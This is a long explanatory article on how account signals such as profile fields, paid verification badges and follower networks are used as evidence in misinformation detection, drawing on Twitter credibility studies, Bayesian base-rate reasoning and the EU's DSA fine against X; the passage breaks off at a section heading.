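# Social media profiles, follower networks and track records as evidence in misinformation detection

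## What an account can tell a misinformation detector about a post

Misinformation detection is the task of estimating whether a message is false or misleading, usually with a computer program and on more messages than human fact-checkers could read. The program can examine the message's words, images and links, as well as the account that posted it. An account signal is any measurable fact about the account, rather than the message's content, that helps to estimate whether the message is false.

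Tweets about an earthquake in Chile show why the account behind a post might matter. The magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off the coast at 03:34 on 27 February 2010. Twitter users soon reported a tsunami in the coastal towns of Iloca and Duao, but the authorities at first ignored the reports. Other users passed on a tsunami warning for Valparaíso. According to *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, 2013), the tsunami in Iloca and Duao was real and among the most devastating parts of the disaster, while the Valparaíso warning was a false rumour.

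The wording of a post from that night reporting that the sea has flooded Iloca does not show whether the report is true. The post is short and plausible after such an earthquake, but so is the false post about Valparaíso. If the author has posted about fishing on that stretch of coast for two years, and a dozen people from the town follow the account, a stranger has some reason to think that the author can see the water. Few readers would give the same post as much weight if it came from an account that opened an hour ago and has already announced tsunamis in six cities.

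In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) had eight experts label 1,230 claims from 29 datasets that researchers use to train and test detectors. Each expert found that at least half of the claims were impossible to assess without searching for further evidence. One example is the claim that "the senator" said the earth is flat, which nobody can check without knowing which senator. They suggest that dates, authors and other context may help. However, knowing who spoke can make a claim checkable without revealing whether the speaker tends to be right.

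Account signals come in three main kinds. Profile fields include the profile description (or bio, the account holder's short self-description), the age of the account and any verification badge. The follower network is the graph of which accounts follow which. A track record is how many of an account's earlier posts someone has judged correct and how many incorrect.

### From a post to a verdict

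A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new posts into classes, here false and not false. In *Fake News Detection on Social Media*, Shu, Sliva and colleagues (2017) defined the task as a function that takes the record of who posted a story, in which posts and when, and returns 1 if the story is fake and 0 if it is not.

Before any of that, the program has to turn the record into numbers. An account might become 412 (days since registration), 96 (followers), 1 (has a bio) and 0 (no badge), to use illustrative values. A simple classifier such as logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total z into a score between 0 and 1:

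score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels on the examples as closely as possible. The detector then flags any post that scores above a threshold, often 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more false posts but also flags more true ones.

The weights can only be as good as the truth labels, the verdicts that researchers attach to posts or stories for training and testing. Many labels come from professional fact-checkers. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), one fact-checker in each of four countries labelled 500 posts per platform, a colleague independently labelled 100 of them, and the two settled their disagreements by discussion. Such careful labelling is slow. In their daily work, fact-checkers also choose what to check, so the share of false posts in their archives is a poor guide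 to the share on a platform. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) drew on the archive of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, but left out its verdicts on social media posts because these were "predominantly evaluated as fake". Different organisations can also reach different verdicts on the same claim, as *FACTors* (2025) points out.

The easier method is to rate websites and give every post the rating of the site it links to. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) does this with scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites on nine criteria, and warns that the scores do not measure the accuracy of individual articles. They also cannot cover posts without links, such as a plain-text post about Iloca. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X, matched links against lists of low- and high-credibility sites and could label only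 about 2.2% of its records.

A website rating is a proxy for whether a post is true, and the two can differ. This is especially a problem when a detector uses account signals. If the label is a judgement about the source, a detector that uses facts about the source can score well by reconstructing the label, so a high score doesn't show that it can tell true posts from false ones. Shu and colleagues saw this problem in a dataset whose labels came from BS Detector, a browser extension that flags links to listed sites. They wrote that a model trained on that data "is really learning the parameters of BS Detector".

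### What the scores measure

*FakeSpotter* (2026) reports a detector's results on a small test set. The detector caught 41 of the 52 false short texts. The published rates imply that the set also held 43 true texts, of which the detector wrongly flagged 9.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | (41 + 34) / 95 | 79% |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are false | 41 / 50 | 82% |
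| Recall | Share of false texts that the detector flags | 41 / 52 | 79% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, low if either is low | 2 × 0.82 × 0.79 / (0.82 + 0.79) | 0.80 |

All four measures depend on the threshold, unlike ROC AUC. To compute ROC AUC, one moves the threshold across the whole scale, plots recall against the false positive rate (the share of true texts wrongly flagged), and measures the area under the curve. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen false item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

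All of these numbers measure agreement with the labels. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained a classifier on a widely used collection of real and fake news, but gave it only each article's subject tag. The classifier reached an F1 of 1.000 because the real and fake articles had different tags.

### The Twitter experiments of 2011 to 2013

*Information Credibility on Twitter* (Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, 2011) was an early and thorough test of account signals. The researchers started with 2,524 bursts of Twitter activity from 2010, and a first classifier identified 747 as news. For each of these, seven workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, read ten sample tweets and a short description, then chose between "almost certainly true", "likely to be false", "almost certainly false" and "I can't decide". A label needed five of the seven votes.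 The researchers had removed a fifth option, "likely to be true", because workers in a trial round chose it for nearly everything.

Castillo and colleagues recorded how long ago each account was registered, its numbers of past tweets, followers and accounts followed, and whether it had a verified badge, a bio and a homepage. They classified each burst of tweets as a whole, so they averaged these features over all the accounts in it. A decision tree using every kind of feature separated 306 "almost certainly true" topics from 302 doubtful ones with 86% accuracy. Accuracy was about 73% with seven account features alone and about 74% with text features alone, and the researchers concluded that neither set was enough by itself.

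The labels recorded workers' impressions of credibility, not whether the topics were true, so the 86% is the rate at which the tree matched those impressions. Workers judged each topic from ten tweets and wrote one sentence of justification, and no fact-checker established what had happened. Castillo and colleagues said they wanted to approximate "users' perceptions of credibility". Of the 302 topics they classed as "false", 237 were rated only "likely to be false", even after the option workers chose most often had been removed.

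The 2013 paper reworked the experiment and reported much weaker results. With 152 credible and 136 doubtful topics, the best classifiers reached about 62% accuracy and a ROC AUC of 0.64. Always guessing "credible" would have scored 53%. A two-stage version did better on tweets from before each burst's peak, with an AUC of 0.86. Castillo and colleagues then applied the system to the Chilean earthquake, and this time the human labellers separated confirmed truths from false rumours. There were 27 clusters of true tweets and three of false ones. The system identified one of the three false clusters and classified 27 of the 30 clusters correctly overall. Calling every cluster true would also have got 27 right, although the reported weighted F1 of 0.889 makes the result look better than that. Three false clusters are also too few to establish much.

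They conceded in their closing pages that they had "largely ignored the past history of users". Although their system could count an account's followers, it could not distinguish an account with a good record from one that had spread rumours before.

### Reliability and the things that resemble it

They had left out reliability, which is how often what an account posts is true. The literature seldom separates reliability from related concepts. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya et al., 2024) found no agreed definition of credibility, only varying combinations of believability, trustworthiness and reliability. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied perceived credibility, which describes how readers judge a post, not whether it is true.

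Authenticity, another separate property, means that an account belongs to whoever it claims to. Castillo and colleagues mention in their first paper that in November 2010 a hacker took over the Twitter account of the Indonesian president's adviser on disaster management and posted a tsunami warning. The account was genuine and its owner had an expert's job, but the warning was false. Official sources can also make mistakes without being hacked. One of the confirmed truths in the Chilean sample was that the navy had admitted a mistake in its information about the tsunami warning.

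Popularity is no better as a sign of credibility, because engagement and follower counts can favor different accounts. Science Feedback compared accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation with credible ones during October 2025. On X, the repeat misinformers drew about ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with comparable followings. On every platform, however, the credible accounts had more followers on average.

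An automated account can be reliable overall and still post something false. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system operated by the US Geological Survey (USGS), reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. USGS acknowledged in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) that no such earthquake had happened. According to The Washington Times (2025), this was the system's first false alarm in more than 170 alerts since 2019. A bot detector would be correct to flag an account that automatically relayed these alerts, yet the account would be far more reliable than most people. It would still have posted a false alert that morning, because a high rate of accuracy doesn't guarantee that any single post is true.

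If a famous person repeats rumours, their account is authentic and popular, and many readers believe it, but it is unreliable. A badge that confirms the person's identity does not make the account more reliable.

The anonymous witness in Iloca is a harder case. This author may have no public name, no credentials, few followers and a cold account, one with little or no history from which to estimate reliability. Yet the post is true. A detector that treats the missing history as a sign of falsehood will suppress the person best placed to know. It is better to treat a lack of evidence about the account as neutral and look for evidence elsewhere.

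When a physician also writes outside medicine, averaging accuracy across all their posts is misleading. If a hypothetical physician is correct in 95 of 100 posts on medicine and 12 of 20 posts on elections, the pooled accuracy is 107 out of 120, or 89%, which is too low for the medical posts and much too high for the election posts. Expertise is evidence about the subjects it covers, so a detector has to identify a post's subject before it can use the author's expertise.

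### How far one signal should move the estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In odds form it reads:

odds that the post is false, given the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The odds that a post is false before considering the signal come from the base rate, the share of all posts that are false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the signal is among false posts than among true ones.

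If 5% of posts are false and an account signal has a likelihood ratio of 4 (both figures are illustrative), a post with the signal has about a 17% chance of being false. The odds before seeing the signal are 1:19, and multiplying by 4 gives 4:19, which is a probability of 4 / (4 + 19). In a sample of 1,000 posts, 50 would be false. If the signal appears on 40% of false posts and 10% of true ones, it appears on 20 false posts and 95 true ones. Deleting every post with the signal would remove all 115. Sending them to a human reviewer is much easier to defend.

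Many people expect a figure well above 17%. Psychologists know the error as the base-rate fallacy, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces its consequences for classifiers: precision depends on how common the target is, while ROC summaries do not. The formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out, is Bayes' rule in another form. With base rate p,

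precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

The detector in *FakeSpotter* has a recall of 79% and a false positive rate of 21%, so it is about 3.8 times as likely to flag a false text as a true one (its likelihood ratio). Its precision was 82% on a test set where more than half of the texts were false. If only 5% of texts were false and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 17% and its F1 from 0.80 to 0.27, while its accuracy would stay at 79%. A program that called every text true would have 95% accuracy in that setting, with a recall of zero.

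Real base rates vary widely between platforms. Science Feedback sampled posts in proportion to their views, on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, and found misinformation in about 1% of them on LinkedIn, 11% on X and 25% on TikTok. Among posts with a signal whose likelihood ratio is 4, those figures would rise to about 4%, 32% and 57%. These subjects are prone to misinformation, and half of the search terms were ambiguous or typical of misleading claims, so the share across all of a platform's posts is probably lower.

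If a post starts with a 5% probability of being false, a single signal needs a likelihood ratio above 19 to make falsehood more likely than not. Several weaker signals can have the same effect together, but only if they are separate pieces of evidence. Two independent signals with a ratio of 4 each would raise the probability to 46%. But a new account also tends to have few followers and a short history, so multiplying all three ratios counts much the same fact three times. Account signals can also overlap with the text. If bad accounts write in a recognisable style, a detector that has read the post already has some of the information the account could provide. A signal can also lower the probability, from 5% to about 1.3% if it is four times less common among false posts than among true ones.

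Logistic regression does the same calculation using logarithms, which turn the multiplication of odds into addition. The classifier's weighted sum estimates the log odds that a post is false. Because training fits all the weights together, it can divide the weight between overlapping signals instead of counting each in full. The constant term reflects the base rate of the training data, so a detector trained on a collection in which half the posts are false will overestimate the probability that a post in an ordinary feed is false until someone adjusts the constant.

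### The argument for account signals

There is evidence that information about sources can be powerful. *Fake News Theories* (2026) compared features drawn from ten theories of deception and persuasion, and source credibility came out as the strongest predictor when the data included details of the publisher. The paper itself warns against concluding that publisher credibility is intrinsically the strongest determinant of misinformation. To get from a result like that to a working detector of false posts, one has to accept four premises:

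1. Accounts differ in reliability.
2. Observable features of accounts track the difference.
3. The relation holds across time and topics.
4. People who want to deceive cannot cheaply fake the features.

The argument needs all of these premises. If accounts were equally reliable, knowing which account published a post would not help a detector judge whether it was true. If their reliability differed but the available data did not reflect the difference, every likelihood ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at the base rate. Experiments with labels like those of 2011, which recorded what a crowd found believable, cannot establish the second premise, because it concerns truth.

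If the third premise fails, a detector could be right about last year's health rumours but wrong about this year's election, and its original test scores would not reveal the change. The fourth premise is the only one that using the detector can undermine. Once the detector treats a post as less suspicious because the account has a large following, people who spread falsehoods have a new reason to buy followers.

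## Profile descriptions, verification badges and other profile fields

The profile is the easiest part of an account to collect. A single request to a platform's API (its interface for other programs) can return the registration date, the badge, the description, the location the owner typed in, and the numbers of posts, followers and accounts followed. The platform records some of these fields, such as the registration date, which nobody can backdate when opening an account. The account holder writes others, such as the description, and can easily change them.

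### Turning a profile into numbers

The recorded fields need little preparation. Follower counts run from zero to many millions, so researchers often take their logarithm. An increase from 100 to 1,000 followers then counts as much as one from 1,000 to 10,000, and a few celebrities no longer dominate the data.

Castillo and colleagues recorded only whether a profile had a description. A richer method uses word vectors, which represent each word as a list of perhaps 300 numbers. A program derives these vectors from a large body of text so that words with similar contexts get similar vectors. The detector then averages the vectors of the words in the description, position by position. For example, if "retired" had the invented two-number vector (0.2, 0.5), "nurse" had (0.8, 0.1) and "Ohio" had (−0.1, 0.6), the description "retired nurse Ohio" would become (0.3, 0.4).

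This lets a detector treat a retired midwife in Indiana much like the nurse in Ohio, even if no midwife appeared in its training data. But averaging discards word order, so "doctor, not a patient" and "patient, not a doctor" have exactly the same average. A language model that processes whole sentences can distinguish them.

Researchers also infer traits that the profile does not state. The usual raw material is the account's old posts. To estimate a person's age, for example, a program can use a list of words with weights that an earlier study fitted to people of known age:

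predicted age = constant + sum of (weight of each word × that word's share of everything the account wrote)

Suppose the constant is 23, "grandchildren" has a weight of 900 and "homework" has a weight of −600 (all illustrative). If each word makes up 0.5% of an account's text, "grandchildren" adds 4.5 years, "homework" subtracts 3, and the estimated age is 24.5. That would be too low for a teacher who has grandchildren.

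*The Role of User Profiles for Fake News Detection* (Shu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) estimated age in this way and used similar tools for other traits. One program inferred personality from tweets. Another guessed each user's city from words associated with particular places, because few users entered a useful location in their profiles. The study estimated political leaning from each user's interests, on a scale from −1 (right) to 1 (left). An image classifier sorted profile pictures into 1,000 types of object, and the study compressed the result to ten numbers.

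They said that the accuracy of these estimates was "not guaranteed and not the focus of this paper". That is a reasonable choice if the only aim is to sort stories, since a wrong guess about someone's age can still be a useful number. But it changes what the number means. "Age" here is the degree to which someone's vocabulary resembles that of older people, and this makes it a fact about the text of old posts as much as about the person. (The harm that such guesses can do to the people concerned is a separate matter.)

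### Averaging over everyone who shared a story

The 2019 study is the best-known test of how much profiles can add. Its data came from *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018), which collected stories from two fact-checking sites, PolitiFact for politics and GossipCop for celebrity news, along with the tweets that shared them. The study used 361 true and 361 false stories from PolitiFact, and 4,513 of each from GossipCop. About 160,000 Twitter accounts had shared the political stories and 210,000 the celebrity ones.

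Because the classifier labeled stories, Shu and colleagues combined the profiles of all the accounts that shared a story into one list of numbers. They described each account with six recorded fields (badge, account age, posts, "favorites", followers and accounts followed) plus the inferred traits, then averaged each value across the accounts. If three accounts aged 100, 900 and 2,000 days shared a story, its account-age feature was 1,000. They trained on a random 80% of stories, tested on the other 20%, and averaged the results of five such runs.

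For comparison, they turned each article's text into features in two ways. One used a program called LIWC to count words in psychological categories such as emotion, and the other analysed how the article's clauses relate to each other rhetorically. The F1 scores were as follows:

| Features | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical structure of the text | 0.781 | 0.593 |
| Word categories in the text | 0.834 | 0.730 |
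| Six recorded profile fields | 0.865 | 0.895 |
| Inferred traits | 0.823 | 0.962 |
| All profile features | 0.904 | 0.966 |
| All profile features and word categories | 0.919 | 0.963 |

On these figures, the profiles of the users who share a story are more useful for classifying it than its text, and adding the text to the profiles improves the results only a little. The best results came from a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, but logistic regression and other simple methods also scored at least 0.84.

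The result may not carry over to a detector that judges individual posts. The text baselines are old and fairly weak, so the comparison doesn't show that profiles beat a good analysis of the article's text. More importantly, the features describe a story's whole audience, with an average of about 376 shares for each PolitiFact story and 90 for each GossipCop one. A detector judging a new post has only one account to go on, and a story with hundreds of profiles to average has already spread. The study didn't test how well one profile predicts whether one post is true.

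The scores in the GossipCop column also have an alternative explanation. GossipCop mostly covers false stories, so FakeNewsNet takes all its true celebrity stories from E! Online. A classifier could therefore do very well by detecting the kind of person who shares E! Online articles. The inferred traits, which scored 0.962 on their own, are well suited to this because they are derived from people's recent tweets. Their score should not be read as a finding about the personalities of people who believe false gossip.

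### Why registration dates mattered so much

Shu and colleagues then examined which features the random forest relied on most. Each split in a decision tree divides a group of stories in two, and a good split leaves each part less mixed than the whole. The standard measure of mixture is Gini impurity. For a group in which a fraction p of the stories are false, it equals 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a group that is all true or all false. A feature's importance is the total reduction in impurity from all the splits that use it, averaged over the trees.

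Account age had the highest importance score, at 0.937. The verification badge was a distant second at 0.099, followed by political leaning (0.063), personality (0.036) and number of posts (0.035). These scores add up to more than 1, although the software the researchers used normally scales the importances in a forest to total 1. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. It seems safest to treat the scores as a ranking, with account age far ahead of the rest.

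In the paper's data, users in the group that tended to share false stories had registered earlier than users in the group that shared true ones, by about 132 days for PolitiFact and 49 for GossipCop. The paper explains the top ranking of registration time by suggesting that newly created accounts may be more likely to exist for spreading false news, which is plausible but contradicts these figures. A high importance score does not show the direction of a relationship, so it is compatible with either pattern.

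The group comparison was also poorly suited to finding throwaway accounts, because the researchers had first used a tool called Botometer to remove accounts that were probably automated. This may well have removed some of the throwaway accounts on which their explanation depends.

A gap of 132 days, on accounts that are typically several years old, is almost useless for judging a single account but can dominate a classifier of stories, largely because account age is averaged over everyone who shares a story. Suppose account ages have a standard deviation of 900 days (an illustrative figure). If one picks an account at random from each group, the one that shares false stories will be the older of the two only about 54% of the time. But the average age of 376 independent accounts has a standard deviation of only about 46 days. If the 132-day gap held across all sharers, a false story's sharers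 would have a higher average age than a true story's about 98% of the time.

Averaging does the same for differences that have nothing to do with honesty. In particular, account age may reveal when a story was published. The FakeNewsNet paper calculated ages from the "current date", meaning the date of the analysis, instead of the date of the tweet. For example, a story from June 2012 and another from June 2017 might each be shared only by accounts that were exactly two years old at the time. If researchers downloaded the profiles in June 2018, they would record the first group's accounts as eight years old and the second group's as three.

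If a collection's true and false stories come from different periods, a classifier can exploit this without learning anything about the people who posted them. The direction of the difference in account age depends on which class of stories is older, so it can reverse from one collection to the next. Published results roughly fit this pattern. In FakeNewsNet's own figures, accounts that posted false political stories had a mean age of 2,214 days, compared with 2,167 for those that posted true ones, and the order was reversed for celebrity stories. The 2019 paper, which used selected groups from the same source, found that the accounts on the false side were older for both kinds of story.

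This does not prove that publication dates produced the result, because long-standing users may really have shared more false political stories in those years. A simple way to test the two explanations would be to measure each account's age on the day of the tweet and compare true and false stories from the same month. A feature that still distinguished true from false stories after both changes would be useful. Shu and colleagues split their stories at random, so the training and test stories came from the same mixture of dates, and any shortcut based on publication date would have worked equally well on both.

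The other fields have a similar problem. Twitter's rules did not allow FakeNewsNet to include the tweets and profiles, so it was published as a set of identifiers and a program for downloading the rest. A team that ran the program a year later would have obtained the same stories, but with new followers, edited descriptions and changed badges in the profiles. Accounts that had closed in the meantime would be missing. Two papers can therefore both report results on FakeNewsNet while using rather different profile data.

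### When a field points the other way

*The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the largest early comparison of people who spread true and false news. It traced about 126,000 cascades of tweets between 2006 and 2017 about stories that fact-checking organisations had judged. The main finding was that falsehood spread farther and faster than truth. The study compared accounts partly to see whether influential users could explain this, but the people who spread false news had fewer followers and newer accounts.

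The table shows what each field looked like among accounts that shared false stories, relative to those that shared true ones.

| Field | Shu and colleagues (2019) | FakeNewsNet averages (2018) | Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Older | Older for politics, newer for celebrities | Newer |
| Badge | Less common | Not compared | Less common |
| Followers | Fewer | More | Fewer |
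| Accounts followed | More | More | Fewer |

Only the verification badge points in the same direction in every column that includes it. The first two columns disagree about followers even though they draw on the same collection, probably because they include different users. The FakeNewsNet totals imply that its averages also cover accounts that liked or retweeted posts, and a few accounts with enormous followings can greatly change an average follower count. The 2019 study removed likely bots and compared users at the extremes, mostly those who had shared only false or only true stories.

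Inferred traits are no more consistent across studies. *Understanding User Profiles on Social Media for Fake News Detection*, an earlier and smaller study by Shu, Wang and Liu with 1,000 users in each group, found that users who shared false stories had slightly higher predicted ages. About a year later, the 2019 paper found more of the older-seeming users among those who shared true stories. Estimates of the share of bots also differed. The FakeNewsNet paper reported that bots made up about 22% of accounts involved with false political stories and 9% of those involved with true ones, while the 2019 paper, using the same tool and threshold, got 14.2% and 13.7%.

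A field that carries no information in a new setting does limited damage, because the detector is merely ignoring better evidence, but a field whose association with false posts has reversed is worse than having no field at all. Suppose, for illustration, that old accounts are 1.5 times as common among false posts as among true ones in the training data, but 1.5 times less common on the platform where the detector runs. If 5% of posts are false, the detector will give an old account's post a 7.3% chance of being false when the correct figure is 3.4%. Without the field it would give 5%, which is closer.

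The error is small here because the likelihood ratio is small. If a random forest's predictions depend mostly on one feature, as they did on account age in 2019, a reversal could make it less accurate than guessing. The operator might not notice, because the scores would still look confident and the results on the old test set would be unchanged.

The table compares fields one at a time. Because account age and follower count carry some of the same information, age may be less predictive than the raw comparison suggests once a classifier accounts for follower count, or may even predict the opposite. A mismatch in the table is therefore a reason to retest a model, but doesn't by itself show which of its weights are wrong.

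### What a description is worth

A profile description is a claim by the person whose reliability is in question. Anyone can write "epidemiologist" in a few seconds, whether or not they are one.

Economists have a standard way of thinking about this, which goes back to Michael Spence's work in the 1970s on why employers value degrees. A signal separates two kinds of people if one kind finds it worth sending and the other doesn't. Let b be the benefit of being believed, and let the signal cost reliable people c₁ and unreliable people c₂. The signal separates them when

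c₁ < b < c₂

A medical degree may help distinguish reliable accounts from unreliable ones, if getting one would take too much effort or money for people without the ability or patience to finish. The word "doctor" in a profile does not, because reliable and unreliable accounts can both add it with almost no effort or money. If everyone who would benefit from the word used it, it would be equally common in both groups, and its likelihood ratio would be 1.

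Most people have no wish to pass as epidemiologists, even when they could do so without consequence. A physician who posts under a real name also has a reason to be truthful that an anonymous user lacks, since patients and colleagues can check the claim. The word "physician" can therefore be decent evidence on a named profile that links to a hospital's staff page and almost no evidence on an anonymous one, but a detector that averages word vectors gives it the same weight on both. The word will also become weaker evidence once people learn that the detector counts it in an account's favor. Invented credentials are one of several ways to make an account look reliable.

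Unlike other profile fields, registration dates and long posting histories take time to produce, though people can buy old accounts. Waiting is about as easy for unreliable people as for reliable ones, so an account's age is weak evidence that its owner is reliable.

Even if a detector could catch invented credentials by checking every claim against a professional register, it would still have to deal with the people described in *Perceived Experts Are Prevalent and Influential Within an Antivaccine Community on Twitter* (Harris, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took more than four million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from April 2021 and linked accounts whose posts the same people had shared. They found two large communities, one broadly for the vaccines and one against. They then looked for "perceived experts", accounts whose profiles presented the owner as a medical professional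 or biomedical scientist.

About a tenth of the individual English-language accounts in the antivaccine community were perceived experts. They shared links to low-quality sources at about the same rate as other members of that community, but they linked to academic sources more often and received more likes and retweets than otherwise similar accounts. Within that community, a displayed credential therefore had a likelihood ratio near 1 for low-quality links, so it would do little to help a detector identify reliable accounts. Citing journal articles did not distinguish the reliable accounts either.

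Across both communities, a medical credential might still lower the probability that a post is false, if most people who display one accept the evidence on vaccines. Using that average would also lower the estimated probability for posts by the minority who reject the evidence. The study didn't check whether people who displayed credentials held licences, so the number of genuine experts is unknown. But checking profiles against a professional register would only remove people with false credentials. A licence shows that someone once met a profession's requirements for practice, and a licensed doctor can post a false claim about vaccines as easily as anyone else.

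### The badge that changed its meaning

For years the blue badge on Twitter was much harder to fake, because Twitter gave it to accounts that it judged to be active, notable and authentic. Most holders were journalists, politicians and other public figures. Although the badge certified only identity and prominence, it was the one field with consistent results across the studies above, perhaps because people with a public reputation and an employer have reasons to be careful.

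Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X. On 1 April 2023 the company began withdrawing badges awarded under the old criteria, unless the owner paid for a subscription called X Premium. X now tells users that the checkmark means an account has an active subscription and meets certain conditions, including a display name, a photo, a confirmed phone number, recent activity and no signs of deception or spam. It also says that the checkmark "does not mean that the account has been ID verified". The conditions prevent some paying users from getting a badge, but a patient impostor can meet most of them.

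In *Renting credibility*, a post for the European consumer group BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) complain that X changed what the badge meant without changing how it looked. They say subscriptions start at $3 a month. X says its cheapest tier doesn't include the checkmark, so the badge probably costs a little more, but not enough to affect the argument. The inequality above requires a price that reliable people will pay and unreliable people won't, but a fraudster who expects to make thousands from a fake investment scheme will be more willing to pay a few dollars than a local reporter will. X also gives priority to subscribers' replies, which raises the benefit b for anyone who wants an audience.

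The European Commission also concluded that X's verification badge misled users. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, partly for that reason. The fine also covered X's advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers' access to public data. *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from Poland's communications regulator, UKE, points out that the DSA does not require platforms to verify their users. The badge breached the law because it suggested that X had verified them.

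In March 2026 X proposed remedies for the badge, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). By July it was calling badge holders in Europe "Premium" instead of "verified", but it had kept the same system. X explains the change to European users on its help page and adds, "Spoiler: It's business as usual." The plan that the Commission accepted in July, as set out in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), covers advertising and data access and doesn't mention the badge.

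X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) announced in September that the US government was seeking to join the case on their side, and called it the first challenge to a DSA enforcement decision to reach that court. The next day, Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reported the Commission's reply that it was ready to defend the fine. Whatever the court decides, a detector that uses the badge has to treat it as the product X sells now.

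To see what goes wrong, take a model trained on tweets from before 2023. Suppose that 4% of true posts and 1% of false posts then came from accounts with a badge. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, and with a base rate of 5% the badge lowers the probability of falsehood to 1.3%. Now suppose that after the change 8% of true posts and 12% of false posts come from accounts with a badge. The ratio has become 1.5 and the correct probability is 7.3%. The model, which still multiplies the odds by 0.25, goes on reporting 1.3%. (All of these percentages are illustrative. The size of the real shift would depend on the subject and the country.)

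The model is also wrong about people who have done nothing different. Suppose a journalist had a badge under the old rules and lost it after declining to pay for a new one. Under the old weights, the estimated probability that the journalist's next post is false rises overnight from 1.3% to about 5.1%, even though the journalist's name, employer and habits haven't changed.

Retraining only on recent posts would correct the weight a model gives the badge. If the old posts were kept in the training data, the model would learn one weight for both kinds of badge, and it would be wrong for both periods. It is better to record the old badge and the paid badge as separate fields, which requires knowing when the researchers downloaded each profile. A dataset with only a "verified" column of ones and zeros doesn't distinguish them. Testing on old benchmarks won't reveal the problem either, because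 they contain only the old badge, so a model that has become unreliable on X will still get its original score.

### Country labels

In November 2025 X added a profile panel called "About this account", which the account holder does not write. It shows the country or region where X believes the account is based, the date the account joined, and how many times it has changed its username. Users quickly found popular accounts that presented themselves as American and commented on American politics, but whose labels showed other countries.

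The location label is most useful to a detector when compared with the profile description. Someone who claims to be a mother in Texas but has posted from another continent for three years has probably made a false claim about where she lives. She chose to display that claim, but would rather hide the contradiction. Hiding it takes little effort, since a virtual private network (VPN) can make a connection appear to come from another country. X has warned that travel can also make the label misleading.

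Using the country as a separate input to a classifier is harder to justify, because if the training data contain many false posts from one country, the classifier will mark down everyone who lives there. Even a clear mismatch between the country label and the profile description is evidence only about the account's authenticity. A student from Iloca at a university in Madrid would have a Spanish label and a Chilean description, and might well be the first person on X to hear from a parent that the sea had reached the family's house.

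## Follower counts and follower networks

Unlike a country label, a follower network might explain why a student in Madrid would hear so quickly about a flood in Iloca, if the network includes the town's fishermen, its school and half of the student's old class.

Detectors use follower data in three ways. The number of followers indicates how many people a post could reach. Following an account may be a sign of trust in it. An account's connections may also indicate what it tends to post, because connected people often have similar habits.

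### What a follow means

Follower counts are most useful for deciding which posts to check first. They are weak evidence that a post is false, and the studies of profiles disagreed about whether a low or a high count suggests misinformation. *Multimodal Misinformation Detection Using Early Fusion of Linguistic, Visual, and Social Features* (2025) found that accounts posting false tweets had fewer followers overall. But the verified accounts had very large followings, and misinformation from them drew more than twice the retweets and almost three times the likes.

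Suppose a post from an account with 500,000 followers has a 10% chance of being false, and a post from an account with 200 followers has a 60% chance of being false. If every follower sees the post, the expected number of people who see a falsehood is 50,000 for the large account and 120 for the small one. A fact-checker with time for only one post should check the large account's, even though it is probably true. These estimates are rough because platforms now fill much of a reader's feed with posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow.

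Inferring trust from a link between accounts takes more interpretation. Rath, Morales and Srivastava (2021) built *SCARLET*, a model that predicts who will pass on a false story. They treated credibility as a property of an account and trust as a property of a link, so an account that many people find credible can still have a follower who doesn't trust it. They computed trust partly from the follower network and partly from retweets. They used the share of an account's tweets that are retweets as a proxy for how much it trusts others, and the average number of retweets it receives as a proxy for how much others trust it.

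A retweet at least passes something on, whereas people follow accounts for many reasons unrelated to believing them. They follow a cousin, an employer, a football club or a shop running a prize draw. Journalists follow politicians whose claims they expect to check, and activists follow opponents to argue with them. Some people follow back out of politeness, and some followers are paid-for fake accounts.

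A follow is also better evidence of a past choice than of current trust. Earlier research found that people seldom unfollow accounts, even those that spread health misinformation, and *Follow Nudges without Budges* (Kurek, Budak and colleagues, 2025) found that they are slow to add better sources too. The researchers bought adverts on X aimed at followers of five accounts that had spread false health stories, each with at least 450,066 followers. The adverts promoted either a US health agency or a group of scientists who explain health research. X showed the adverts 28,582 times, and users clicked on them 296 times. The scientists, who shared their follower list, had gained three followers.

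### Why neighbours resemble each other

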